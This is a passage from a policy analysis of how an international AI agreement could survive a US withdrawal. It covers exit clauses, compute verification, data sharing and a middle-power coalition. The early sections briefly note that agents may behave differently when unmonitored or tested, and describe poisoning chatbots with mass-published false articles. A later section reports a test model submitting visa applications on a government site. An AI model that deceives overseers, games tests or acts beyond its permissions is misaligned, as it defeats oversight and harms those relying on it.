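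A government could get around this by retraining its agents, replacing them or giving the work to people. The other members would have to verify which agents it was using, including those on secret networks, and nobody has shown how to do that reliably. The article concentrates on agents that governments use, but private companies train most frontier models. So the treaty would also have to require each member to impose similar rules on its companies, though a departing state could repeal them.

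The agents may also be unreliable. The article describes a 2025 competition in international law in which AI-written arguments earned average to superior scores, though the judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. Models have improved since then, so legal skill may no longer be the main obstacle. It is harder to know whether an agent will still follow the treaty when it detects no monitoring, especially since a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached a decision.

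Someone could also try to mislead the agents. One pro-Russian network published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models, and in later tests leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least a third of the time. A government could use the same method to spread false evidence about how members had interpreted a treaty. Agents would be less vulnerable if they relied only on an official set of documents. The article described the agents of its time as too brittle to use directly in this role.

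### Whether a costly exit backfires

If an agreement is hard to leave, states may refuse to join it, and members may cheat instead of withdrawing. Finke takes both risks seriously, especially for AI, because governments may change their minds about its dangers and benefits more quickly than in other fields.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a strict exit clause. A state must give 12 months' notice, and if it is at war when that period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. No nuclear-armed state has signed the treaty, so the case shows that a strict clause is easiest to obtain from countries that have little to give up. It does not show that the clause kept nuclear-armed states away, because the treaty's ban on their weapons is enough to explain their absence.

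Scher and colleagues reply that an AI agreement needs barriers to withdrawal because one exit could start a race to superintelligence. A promise that is hard to abandon also gives the other members more confidence, so they may accept stricter limits. Their draft also tries to make cheating risky by tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and allowing up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country.

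Whether a state leaves openly or cheats depends on how much it expects to lose by each. Suppose that a state would lose 100, in arbitrary units, by giving up its chips when it left, and the same amount if inspectors caught it cheating. If they had a 60 per cent chance of catching it, its expected loss from cheating would be 60, so it would do better to cheat than to leave openly. To make open withdrawal the better choice, the members would have to reduce the loss from leaving below 60, improve their inspections or punish cheating more heavily.

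The draft by Scher and colleagues gives a government that has decided to build superintelligence little reason to announce its plans a year in advance by withdrawing lawfully. The draft's council could make a state that violated the agreement give up AI hardware, but a state that withdrew lawfully would also have to give up its large chip clusters. Either state could face military action if it tried to build superintelligence.

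Severe exit terms may therefore make the largest member less willing to join, and the others may be unable to enforce them if it leaves. Long notice, continued inspections and lasting confidentiality would burden it much less and would help the remaining members prepare.

The other members should be able to impose any heavier penalty without the departing state's help. Scher and colleagues suggest placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it after a withdrawal. This is more practical than asking a government to destroy its own data centres. But the United States would have to agree to put valuable chips abroad, and the host country would have to be willing to seize them from its most powerful partner.

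## Verification and information sharing after the largest state has left

Once a state has left an agreement, its limits no longer bind that state, so the remaining members have no compliance to verify there. They would still want to know what it was building, because that affects whether their own limits are worth keeping. They would also have to keep checking one another. Some of the evidence for both tasks can come only from inside the departing state, the remaining members hold some themselves, and anyone can collect the rest.

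### Evidence from inside the departing state

The strongest evidence about AI training comes from inside data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe methods that could check a declared training run roughly as follows:

1. The developer declares the run and provides protected records of its code, data and results.
2. Inspectors repeat parts of the run on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results.
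3. Sensors, such as power meters, estimate how much computing the data centre did altogether.
4. If the declared work doesn't add up to that total, the data centre has done something its owner did not declare.

Security features inside the chips, or devices that intercept the data passing between them, could provide similar evidence. These methods could establish which model a data centre trained and how much compute it used. Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get around them until the technology improves. In the meantime, physical inspections can often take its place, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. None of these checks would reveal a data centre that the inspectors did not know about.

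Electricity records could help find hidden sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied a group of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. This is the most an owner could keep unregistered under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. With cooling, the group draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use much less power at night, so this steady load stands out if it has its own meter.

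A load of this size doesn't stand out behind the meter of a much larger customer. To find groups hidden this way, inspectors might have to visit around 30,000 American sites a year, about as many as the US workplace safety agency inspects now. British Columbia's power company set a precedent for this kind of search when it compared readings across its network to find illegal cannabis farms with loads of about the same size. It cut electricity theft by more than 80 per cent.

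If the United States left, inspectors would lose access to its data centres and foreign governments would have no right to its meter readings. Records from before the exit would still show what American companies had trained, but they would not cover later models.

### Evidence that the remaining members hold

The remaining members could still inspect their own data centres and use their own electricity records. They could also learn something about the United States from the chip trade.

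Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that few companies make the essential parts. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced chips, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on them. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make the high-speed memory. Members that hosted these companies could count the companies' shipments to America. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database in which researchers already use customs and production data to make rougher estimates of where chips are.

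Shipping records can show roughly how many chips a country has received, but they miss smuggled and domestically made chips and don't show how owners use their chips. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

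American developers might also rent chips in countries that had stayed in the agreement. Those countries could require cloud companies to identify large customers and report heavy use. This would show who had paid for the compute, unless the customer used a front company or split its rentals among several providers. It would be less clear whether the chips had trained a model or only run one. Parshall notes that training and running a model draw electricity in different patterns, so power readings could help distinguish them.

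### Evidence that needs no permission

Satellites can observe a data centre's cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers count and measure cooling units to estimate how much power the computers can use. About 80 per cent of estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. But the method doesn't work for some Amazon buildings because they have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

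Power is also an imperfect guide to compute. Google's data centre in Omaha has compute equivalent to about 199,000 H100s and uses 237 megawatts (MW), according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Chinese site at 81,000 H100s and 170 MW, so Omaha gets about 1.8 times as much compute per megawatt. Epoch AI expects Omaha to have about 4.5 times its present compute by late 2028 but only 1.7 times the power, so an observer who saw only new cooling units would miss most of the increase in compute.

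Satellites reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. They warn that a state trying to hide a site might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that satellite images were better for following construction than for finding unknown sites or showing what a finished site was used for.

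Relying on American satellite companies would be risky, as Ukraine found in 2025. In April 2026, at the US government's request, the Californian company Planet Labs indefinitely stopped releasing images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone (Shakil 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). American satellite licences also let the government order a company to withhold images. The government has never formally used that power, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), which reports that journalists turned to Airbus and Europe's Copernicus satellites instead. Copernicus images are free and show new buildings, but they are too coarse for counting cooling fans. The remaining members would therefore need a contract with a supplier such as Airbus, or sharper satellites of their own.

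Outsiders also rely on building and air-quality permits, which American local governments often publish. A US government that wanted more secrecy could try to restrict these records, and many other countries already publish less.

Anyone with access to a released model can test what it can do. But strong results could come from better algorithms or data rather than a larger training run. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and a company can withhold its best model.

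Whistleblowers and spies can report plans and secret projects, which satellites cannot detect. Whistleblowing would probably become rarer after a lawful exit, because an American employee who reported a huge training run would be exposing something legal and might be prosecuted for revealing secrets. The remaining members could offer rewards and asylum. But they could not copy the American financial regulator's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, because a state outside the agreement would owe no penalties.

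### Which of the 28 mechanisms would survive

The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research as well as training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help verify such restrictions. All would remain possible in the countries that stayed, but most would stop working in the country that left.

| Purpose | Examples | If the United States left | If China left |
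|---|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants | Intelligence continues without American help; interviews only with people abroad; no warrants | The same, but with American intelligence |
| Monitoring declared organisations (12) | Code reviews, resident auditors, tests of models | Tests of released models and checks at foreign chip factories remain | Tests of released models remain; few checks at chip factories |
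| Monitoring declared chips (5) | Reviews of training methods and data | Lost in America, kept for chips in member countries | Lost in China, kept for chips in member countries |
| Keeping dangerous knowledge from spreading (3) | Protecting algorithms and capable models | Little use against a country that already has them | Could slow China if American companies protect their secrets |

About six of the 28 mechanisms would still reveal something about research in the United States. They are whistleblowers, the two kinds of intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers who had moved abroad, tests of released models, and checks at foreign chip factories. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects, so some of the most useful mechanisms would survive in a weaker form.

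A Chinese withdrawal would affect oversight of chips differently from an American one. American companies depend on chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea, while China has its own manufacturer, SMIC. But two of the three main suppliers of chip-design software, Synopsys and Cadence, are American. If China left and the United States stayed, the members could still use that software to monitor or limit Chinese chip designers who relied on it. They would lose that option if the United States left.

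### A ten-member agreement without the United States

Suppose that Britain, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft. The United States then leaves. The table gives rough judgements of what the other nine could still find out.

| Question about the United States | Best remaining evidence | Confidence |
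|---|---|---|
| Where are the large data centres? | Satellite images, permits, news | High above 100 MW, moderate from 10 to 100 MW |
| How much power can a known site use? | Cooling equipment, generators | Fairly high |
| How much compute does it have? | Power estimates, chip sales | Moderate |
| Who is using it? | Company statements, leaks | Low to moderate |
| How large was a particular training run? | Company statements, tests after release | Low, and very low for secret models |
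| Are small sites training a model together? | Intelligence, whistleblowers | Very low |
| What new algorithms have researchers found? | Publications, hiring, released models | Very low until a company publishes or releases something |

The nine could start with public data. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its public database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. The width of that range shows how uncertain even the world total is. Most of the sites in the database are American. Governments could add intelligence and chip records.

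Suppose the nine want to know whether Google's Omaha site has exceeded the old cap. If its chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, the whole site could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three and a half hours. Even if Epoch AI's estimate of the site's compute were wrong by a factor of 1.4, this would take between two and a half and five hours. The nine could therefore establish from satellite images that Google was able to exceed the cap there, but not whether it had. The site's user is also uncertain, since Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind's use of it as speculative.

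Capacity estimates are more useful for very large runs. On the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy the whole Omaha site for nearly five months. The nine could therefore be fairly sure that Omaha alone had not completed such a run within a month of the exit, though they could not rule out a run spread over several sites.

A training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would also make it harder for the nine remaining members to trust one another. About 500 H100s could reach it in two months using less than 1 MW, which is under a tenth of the power at which satellites can reliably detect a site. China could break the cap in an ordinary-looking building, so the other members would still need inspections, electricity records and chip tracking there. A higher cap would be easier to verify but would allow more dangerous training.

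Algorithmic research is the hardest activity to observe. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3 each took fewer than eight H100s to develop. No known method can reliably find such small groups of chips. Testing an idea at full scale takes much more compute, however. Intelligence agencies would also have a limited group to follow, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier. But as AI systems do more of the research, fewer people will know enough to reveal it.

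After a release, the nine could compare a model's abilities with their estimate of the compute used to train it. If the model was more capable than expected, the developer might have used a new algorithm, or the estimate might have been too low. The nine would usually learn about new data centres months before completion, and about training and algorithms much later. It would be safer to plan for what the known data centres could do, without waiting for proof that an American company had done it.

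### Warnings, test methods and access to models

The remaining members would also want safety information that they could not collect themselves. They could get some of it only with an American company's consent, which the US government can block.

| Information | Need for American consent | What the others would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | None once published | All published methods and software |
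| Test results | Companies and the US government for unreleased models | Past results and their own tests of released models |
| Access before release | Companies, and in practice the US government | Nothing guaranteed |
| Incident reports | Companies or the US government, unless another country's law requires them | Reports required by their own laws |

Test methods are the easiest to preserve. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that several national institutes and independent testers already use Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's open-source testing software.

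Access to unreleased models is much less secure. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had tested them. An official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. Earlier that year, the US government had blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

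The White House dropped its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Access returned after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the British institute has no legal power to demand it. The United States remained in the international network of AI institutes throughout. An agreement on testing could therefore lose its most important source of models even if every member stays.

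Incident reports are also likely to go to Washington first. In October the White House's AI task force told companies that they must report and fix security incidents involving their models, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Anthropic had just disclosed that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. The task force specified no penalties for companies that failed to report, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

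Anthropic also published a report, but the report did not name the affected systems. Other governments could read this public version, while American officials received more detail. If the United States left an agreement on incident reports, the EU would still receive the reports its AI Act requires, but probably none about models that companies used only in their American laboratories.

### Where to keep the shared data

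The members would also have to decide who stores the information they share. A single host country is the simplest and cheapest choice, but that country can cut off everyone else. If the United States hosted the database and then left, the others might lose even the reports they had written themselves.

Giving every member a full copy avoids this problem but makes theft more likely. If each of nine copies had an independent 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 17 per cent. The departing state would also leave with a complete copy. Detailed test results are much more sensitive than the test-ban network's data because they could reveal how to misuse a model or get past its safeguards.

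A secretariat could store the data and show each member only what it needed, but it would depend on its host country and on members' money. It should therefore keep an encrypted backup in a second country, with neither site in the United States or China. The members could split the key into ten parts, any six of which could open the backup. If the United States left, it could not open the backup with its one part or stop the holders of the other nine from opening it.

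Every member should have copies of test methods and urgent warnings, because these lose much of their value if they arrive late. Detailed results could stay with the secretariat. The models themselves should stay with their developers, and testers should use them there under supervision. The secretariat should also record what each member downloads, so that if one leaves, the others know what it has taken.

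### Sharing with a state that has left

If the United States left, the remaining members would have to decide whether to keep sending it safety findings. American companies would probably discover many new dangers first, so the members would benefit from continued American warnings. But the United States would have less reason to send them if it received nothing in return.

Safety findings can also help a developer move faster. If an unsolved fault is delaying a model, a foreign researcher's solution could bring its release forward. Some testing techniques draw out a model's full abilities, which helps a developer improve the model as well as assess its risks. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members have not agreed on what to share when disclosing methods could help others reproduce dangerous capabilities.

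Withholding a solution can also hurt the remaining members, because an unsafe American model could harm people everywhere. Suppose a solution would cut the chance of a disaster from 5 per cent to 4, and the disaster would do them 100 units of harm. Sharing the solution would reduce their expected harm by 1 unit, so they should share it unless the faster American progress it allowed would harm them more than that. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the case for sharing is strongest when a finding prevents a severe accident and does little to make a model more capable.

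Warnings about an attack already under way are an easier case. An attack on American computers could soon spread to other countries, so the members should send the United States such warnings even if it sends none. They could share more detailed findings depending on what they received in return. Cutting off all sharing might not persuade the United States to resume its own, just as American countermeasures did not persuade Russia to resume sharing its New START data.

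China might object if its reports reached a state that had left the agreement. A similar objection arose in the Open Skies dispute. The members should therefore let the country that supplied a report decide whether a former member may see it, with an exception, accepted by everyone in advance, for urgent warnings.

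## A coalition of middle powers as the fallback

If the United States left an AI agreement, much of the work of keeping it going would fall to the middle powers. These are states other than the United States and China with enough wealth, technology or market size to matter when they act together. They could continue some of the work by themselves, such as testing models. Some researchers think they could go much further and force both leading states to accept limits.

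### The 20 per cent proposal

The most detailed plan of this kind is *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a paper by the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI. It argues that countries that cannot win a race to superintelligence would do better to stop anyone from winning than to ally themselves with the United States or China and hope that the winner respects their sovereignty.

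Members would use the proposed treaty to push other countries into a separate verification agreement, such as one with the chip monitoring and research restrictions in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The plan has four main parts:

1. The treaty takes effect once its members have at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population. Until then, countries can show that they are willing to join without provoking a superpower while the group is still weak.
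2. Members control exports of AI hardware and software, and restrict imports of AI services from non-members.
3. If an outsider's AI research crosses a defined red line, all members impose the penalty attached to that line at the same time. The penalties rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases, members treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and may claim a right of self-defence.

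The treaty would set the red lines and penalties in advance, so an outsider would know what it risked by crossing them. Because the members would impose the penalties together, the outsider would also find it harder to single out one of them for retaliation.

The paper's trade rules resemble those of the Montreal Protocol, which made staying out more expensive with each new member. They are meant to have a similar effect on the superpowers. If China joined, for example, the United States would face Chinese restrictions as well as everyone else's, and might join too. But the coalition would first have to put pressure on the world's two largest economies without help from either.

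The claim of self-defence is the weakest part legally. The UN Charter recognises the right "if an armed attack occurs", and governments disagree about how far it covers attacks that have not yet happened. An agreement among members cannot create a right to use force against an outsider. The paper's response is that superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons because two nuclear powers can deter each other, while a country that automated AI research first might gain a permanent lead.

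### Who would have to join

Suppose the coalition's members were the European Union, Japan, India, Britain, Canada and South Korea. The table shows their approximate shares in 2025, based on International Monetary Fund and United Nations estimates, with GDP at market exchange rates.

| Member | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18.0% | 5.5% |
| Japan | 3.7% | 1.5% |
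| India | 3.5% | 17.8% |
| Britain | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| Canada | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| South Korea | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Total | 32.1% | 26.7% |

This group would meet both thresholds, but the population threshold is much harder to reach. Without India, the other five would have about 29 per cent of world GDP but only 9 per cent of the population. They could make up the population shortfall by recruiting Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, but they would need all four. India could therefore demand major concessions for joining, as Russia did under the Kyoto Protocol.

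The coalition would also have a largest member, the European Union, which accounts for more than half of the six members' combined GDP. If it left, the other five would have only 14 per cent of world GDP. The treaty would normally continue even if the withdrawal took it below its threshold, but its sanctions would be much weaker.

Governments are far from forming such a group. In September 2026 the leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), but they did not commit to sanctions. Only six countries are listed as signatories of the Paris Call, a more specific declaration that November. Together they have less than 7 per cent of world GDP and 2 per cent of the population.

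### Testing together

Middle powers have made more progress on testing. In April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would work on AI security with other middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada. Britain's AI Security Institute had just found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses, and other governments wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Kendall added that this cooperation should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States.

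The clearest result so far is an agreement with Canada in October. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises cooperation on security standards, regular exchanges about the abilities and risks of frontier models, and more information sharing. The two governments will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. They plan to send some sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Those channels are secure and already exist, but they would need another route to keep a report from Washington.

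The Paris Call covers more countries. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it on 9 November, along with companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) does not list Britain or Germany as signatories, though other states can still join. The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also plan a public repository, which could include testing tools and stress-test results.

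A coalition could do all this without asking the United States to slow down. It would still have trouble getting unreleased models, as Britain discovered when the White House asked American companies to withhold them. The White House said it wanted to secure American systems first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That is a reasonable aim, but a government could use it to justify a much longer delay.

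Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that the British institute rely less on early access. It could help build an industry of independent testers and study how states might verify AI agreements. Because it belongs to neither superpower, it could also mediate impartially between them. The Astralis Foundation, a charitable funder, similarly thinks middle powers could serve as neutral verifiers of agreements. Its *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for work on middle powers' role in AI safety. If China and the United States reached an agreement, they might trust inspectors from a third country more than each other's.

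### Common conditions for selling AI

Members could also require any company that sells AI in their countries to submit models for testing and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act already sets some requirements like these. If Britain, Canada and others adopted the same ones, a company could satisfy them all with one set of tests, and would lose a larger market by leaving. Britain would also gain a legal right to test models sold there.

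How much the coalition could achieve through market access depends on what its members demand. Suppose an American developer earns $25 billion a year in the coalition's markets. It would probably accept tests that cost $1 billion, but it would refuse a limit on training that it expected to cost $40 billion in lost sales elsewhere. Market access is therefore better suited to securing tests and reports than to restraining the most advanced research.

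In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht doubts that even the present European rules would survive if they became a burden. An American developer could ask its government for help, and European governments fear retaliation. Leicht thinks such regulation worked best when few politicians were paying attention, as with the EU's data protection law. Trump's government now watches closely for foreign rules on American technology companies, so new conditions would face resistance from the start.

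Governments can also influence the market as large customers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that public authorities in the European Union spend about 2 trillion euros a year on goods, services and works. It proposes that European, Japanese and South Korean governments reserve a share of their purchases in areas such as telecommunications and critical infrastructure for suppliers that meet common security requirements, and open these contracts to one another's companies. World trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, so the governments would have to rely partly on security exceptions.

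Brookings aims to build up the members' own industries, not to make AI safer. But governments could require safety tests in the same contracts, and a supplier that depended on those contracts would have a reason to keep taking the tests after the United States left an agreement.

### Building a frontier model together

Building a frontier model jointly would be a more expensive way to reduce dependence. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, Oxford Martin School, 2025) argues that middle powers could do this by pooling their computing power, researchers and specialised data. It suggests concentrating on reliable AI for industries that need control over their tools, and on research that doesn't require matching American spending. The precedents include the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus.

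They think that the computing power Europe and its partners have, plan or could soon obtain would probably be enough to produce frontier models within a few years. They acknowledge that keeping up as the frontier moved would be harder and would probably require much more investment. Forethought, a research organisation, does not recommend that middle powers develop their own frontier AI, because they would struggle to catch up with the United States. It advises them to secure access to American models and build up industries that complement AI, such as robots, batteries and semiconductors.

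Brookings compares two earlier European projects to show how a joint effort might succeed or fail. Airbus had its own budget, responsibility for delivering a product and customers that placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a project to create a European cloud and data network, had little capital, and no single organisation was responsible for a product. It never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

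A joint model could help a safety agreement survive. If the United States cut off access, the members would still have an advanced model to study and engineers who knew how to train one. But the project would add a competitor to the AI race. It would also conflict with an agreement to limit training unless the members accepted limits on their own model.

### How much leverage the members have

The middle powers' best source of leverage is the chip supply chain. American chip designers need Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory, and Brookings also lists optics, measuring equipment, wafers and other materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) finds that control of a bottleneck is valuable in almost every scenario it examines, and most valuable where AI advances quickly and the leading models are far ahead of cheaper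 ones.

| Asset | What the members have | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply chain | Essential machines, memory and materials | Chips already installed would keep running |
| Market | Wealthy customers and large public budgets | Access may be worth less than an AI lead |
| Talent | Many leading researchers have ties to middle powers | Many of them work for American companies |
| Compute | About 5% of world capacity in the EU | The United States has about 75% |

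An embargo would take time to work. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, chip factories could keep using the ones they had, though those machines would eventually need parts and maintenance. A memory embargo would hurt sooner because every new AI chip needs memory, but the American company Micron could still supply some, and South Korea would lose one of its most valuable exports. Leicht calls using these bottlenecks to halt AI development economically suicidal.

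The members do not fully control the bottlenecks either. American export rules apply to some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. The most important chip factories are in Taiwan, which relies on the United States for weapons and would be very reluctant to join an embargo against it.

The talent figures also need careful reading. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries outside the United States and China, so a Canadian who has worked in California for 20 years would count. The figure indicates whom middle powers might persuade to return, not whom they could employ today.

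Middle powers spend far less on AI than the United States. Brookings reports that American private investment in AI reached nearly $286 billion in 2025. It expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. The European Union aims to raise 30 billion euros (about $35 billion) in public and private money for large AI computing centres. That is about a twentieth of what the five companies may spend in 2026 alone, and the first centres will not open until around mid-2028. Other positions in the AI supply chain take even longer to build. Vietnam, for example, hopes to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1 to 8 per cent over ten years, according to the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge.

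Even projects meant to make countries more independent often need American chips. Japan's Noetra, which is developing models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. France's Mistral also relies increasingly on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers.

In June 2026, the United States showed how quickly it could use this dependence when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most advanced models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order. Winter-Levy notes that less than two weeks before the order, the company had announced wider access to Mythos for governments and institutions in 15 partner countries.

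Cheap Chinese models with downloadable weights would make a cut-off less damaging, since the United States could not switch them off. They would protect the coalition best if they stayed close to the frontier, but then anyone could download models with dangerous abilities.

### Leaders outside, followers inside

The most basic objection is that the coalition would restrain countries already behind. It might not even include the smallest group of countries that would gain by limiting training while others do not. According to the Oxford Martin figures, the United States and China together have 90 per cent of the world's computing power.

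Supporters of the 20 per cent plan can reply that they don't expect the members' own restraint to solve the problem, because the trade restrictions and penalties are supposed to bring in the leaders. This answers the objection only if the leverage is strong enough, and the paper concedes that it may not be. A superpower that thought superintelligence was near might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory. Sanctions would therefore be weakest when the danger was most immediate, which is why the paper stresses joining early. But early on, governments have less evidence of danger and less reason to accept the plan's burdens.

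### Retaliation and defection

Even a modest coalition would probably provoke an American response. Brookings expects that Washington might attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors or use its alliances to discourage countries from joining.

The American government may already be preparing to discourage rival groups. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, to 35 countries that had endorsed an American statement on AI. According to the draft, countries cannot combine Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was China's AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers. At least five of the six members in the example above belong to Pax Silica. Reuters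 could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

The 20 per cent plan would have members share the cost of retaliation. Suppose the United States imposed tariffs that cost Canada $60 billion. If the six members divided the loss in proportion to GDP, Canada would bear less than $4 billion. But the other five would have to pay Canada the rest, more than $56 billion, and each would be tempted to delay. The United States could also offer Canada lower tariffs to leave the coalition.

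This is Leicht's main criticism of the plan, which Leicht argues offers large rewards for defection and no way for members to back down. Heavy penalties for leaving might help, but they would also discourage countries from joining. Members would need to be convinced that superintelligence threatened their survival or independence, since a government with weaker motives would probably take the American offer.

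Milder arrangements give Washington fewer opportunities to divide the members because they burden each member less. Brookings also proposes that members receive shared computing power and contracts only while they contribute, so a country that left would lose these benefits without the others having to punish it. Major decisions would need a large majority, so no single member could dominate the coalition or block its decisions.

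### Sanctions that could start a war

The plan's last steps might cause the conflict they are meant to prevent. Isolating the United States economically would greatly damage all sides, and many coalition members rely on American forces for defence. China could treat a similar embargo against it as an attempt to stop its economic rise. If members then sabotaged or bombed data centres, they would be attacking a nuclear power, and Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons too.

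The plan's supporters argue that clear red lines reduce the risk of accidental war, and that an uncontrolled race could also end in war or human extinction. For someone who thinks extinction is likely, a small chance of preventing it may justify a serious risk of conflict. But red lines work only if everyone can see when a country crosses them. Outside observers cannot reliably measure a secret training run, so the coalition might act on a false alarm or miss a real breach. A superpower that expected an embargo might also speed up its research before the coalition reached its threshold.

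Leicht adds that the proposal could damage support for AI safety. Americans might see it as foreigners trying to regulate their economy without their consent, and middle-power governments might see it as a request to sacrifice national interests to a global mission. Leicht recommends that those governments prepare for AI they cannot control, for example by protecting their populations against criminals and terrorists who use it. That work would be useful whether or not an agreement survived.

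### The case for an American-led coalition

Many people who want international rules think the United States has to lead. At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to protect against AI risks, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*.

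The United States had just shown that it can stop an American company from releasing a model, but an adviser at a private meeting in Ottawa that month said that nothing would happen if Carney called for a pause. The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

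Chatham House, the British foreign affairs institute, describes an option that goes further, in which a country commits itself fully to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access and security. The country would avoid the cost of building its own capabilities, but the guarantee would be worth little if the superpower could change its mind, as one did over Mythos.

The case for American leadership is strong when the aim is to restrain frontier developers, but much weaker when the aim is to survive an American exit, because a coalition built around the United States would lose its leader just when the other members needed it. At the Ottawa meeting, one participant reported that people at several American AI companies wanted middle powers to do more because they did not trust their own government to act in good faith.

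Middle powers could join an American-led agreement while keeping their own testing institutes, legal powers and channels for sharing reports. These would be easier to set up while the United States was still a member, when it would have less reason to treat them as hostile.

### What the group could keep

Testing and incident reporting are the functions most likely to survive, because the members could base both on their own laws, though they would learn less about unreleased models.

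The group could also preserve norms, in the limited sense of a common standard by which the public could judge developers. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Call although the US government has not, so American companies may keep some ties to a coalition that their government has left, though the promises in the Paris Call are voluntary.

A limit on the leading developers would probably not survive an American withdrawal. The remaining members could enforce it on training in their own countries, but that would cover a small share of frontier development, and American companies could move their work home. The coalition could restrain those companies only by cutting off their access to chips or markets for long enough to outweigh the value of an AI lead. For now, its members could not sustain that without American chips, cloud services and military protection, all of which the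 United States could withdraw first.
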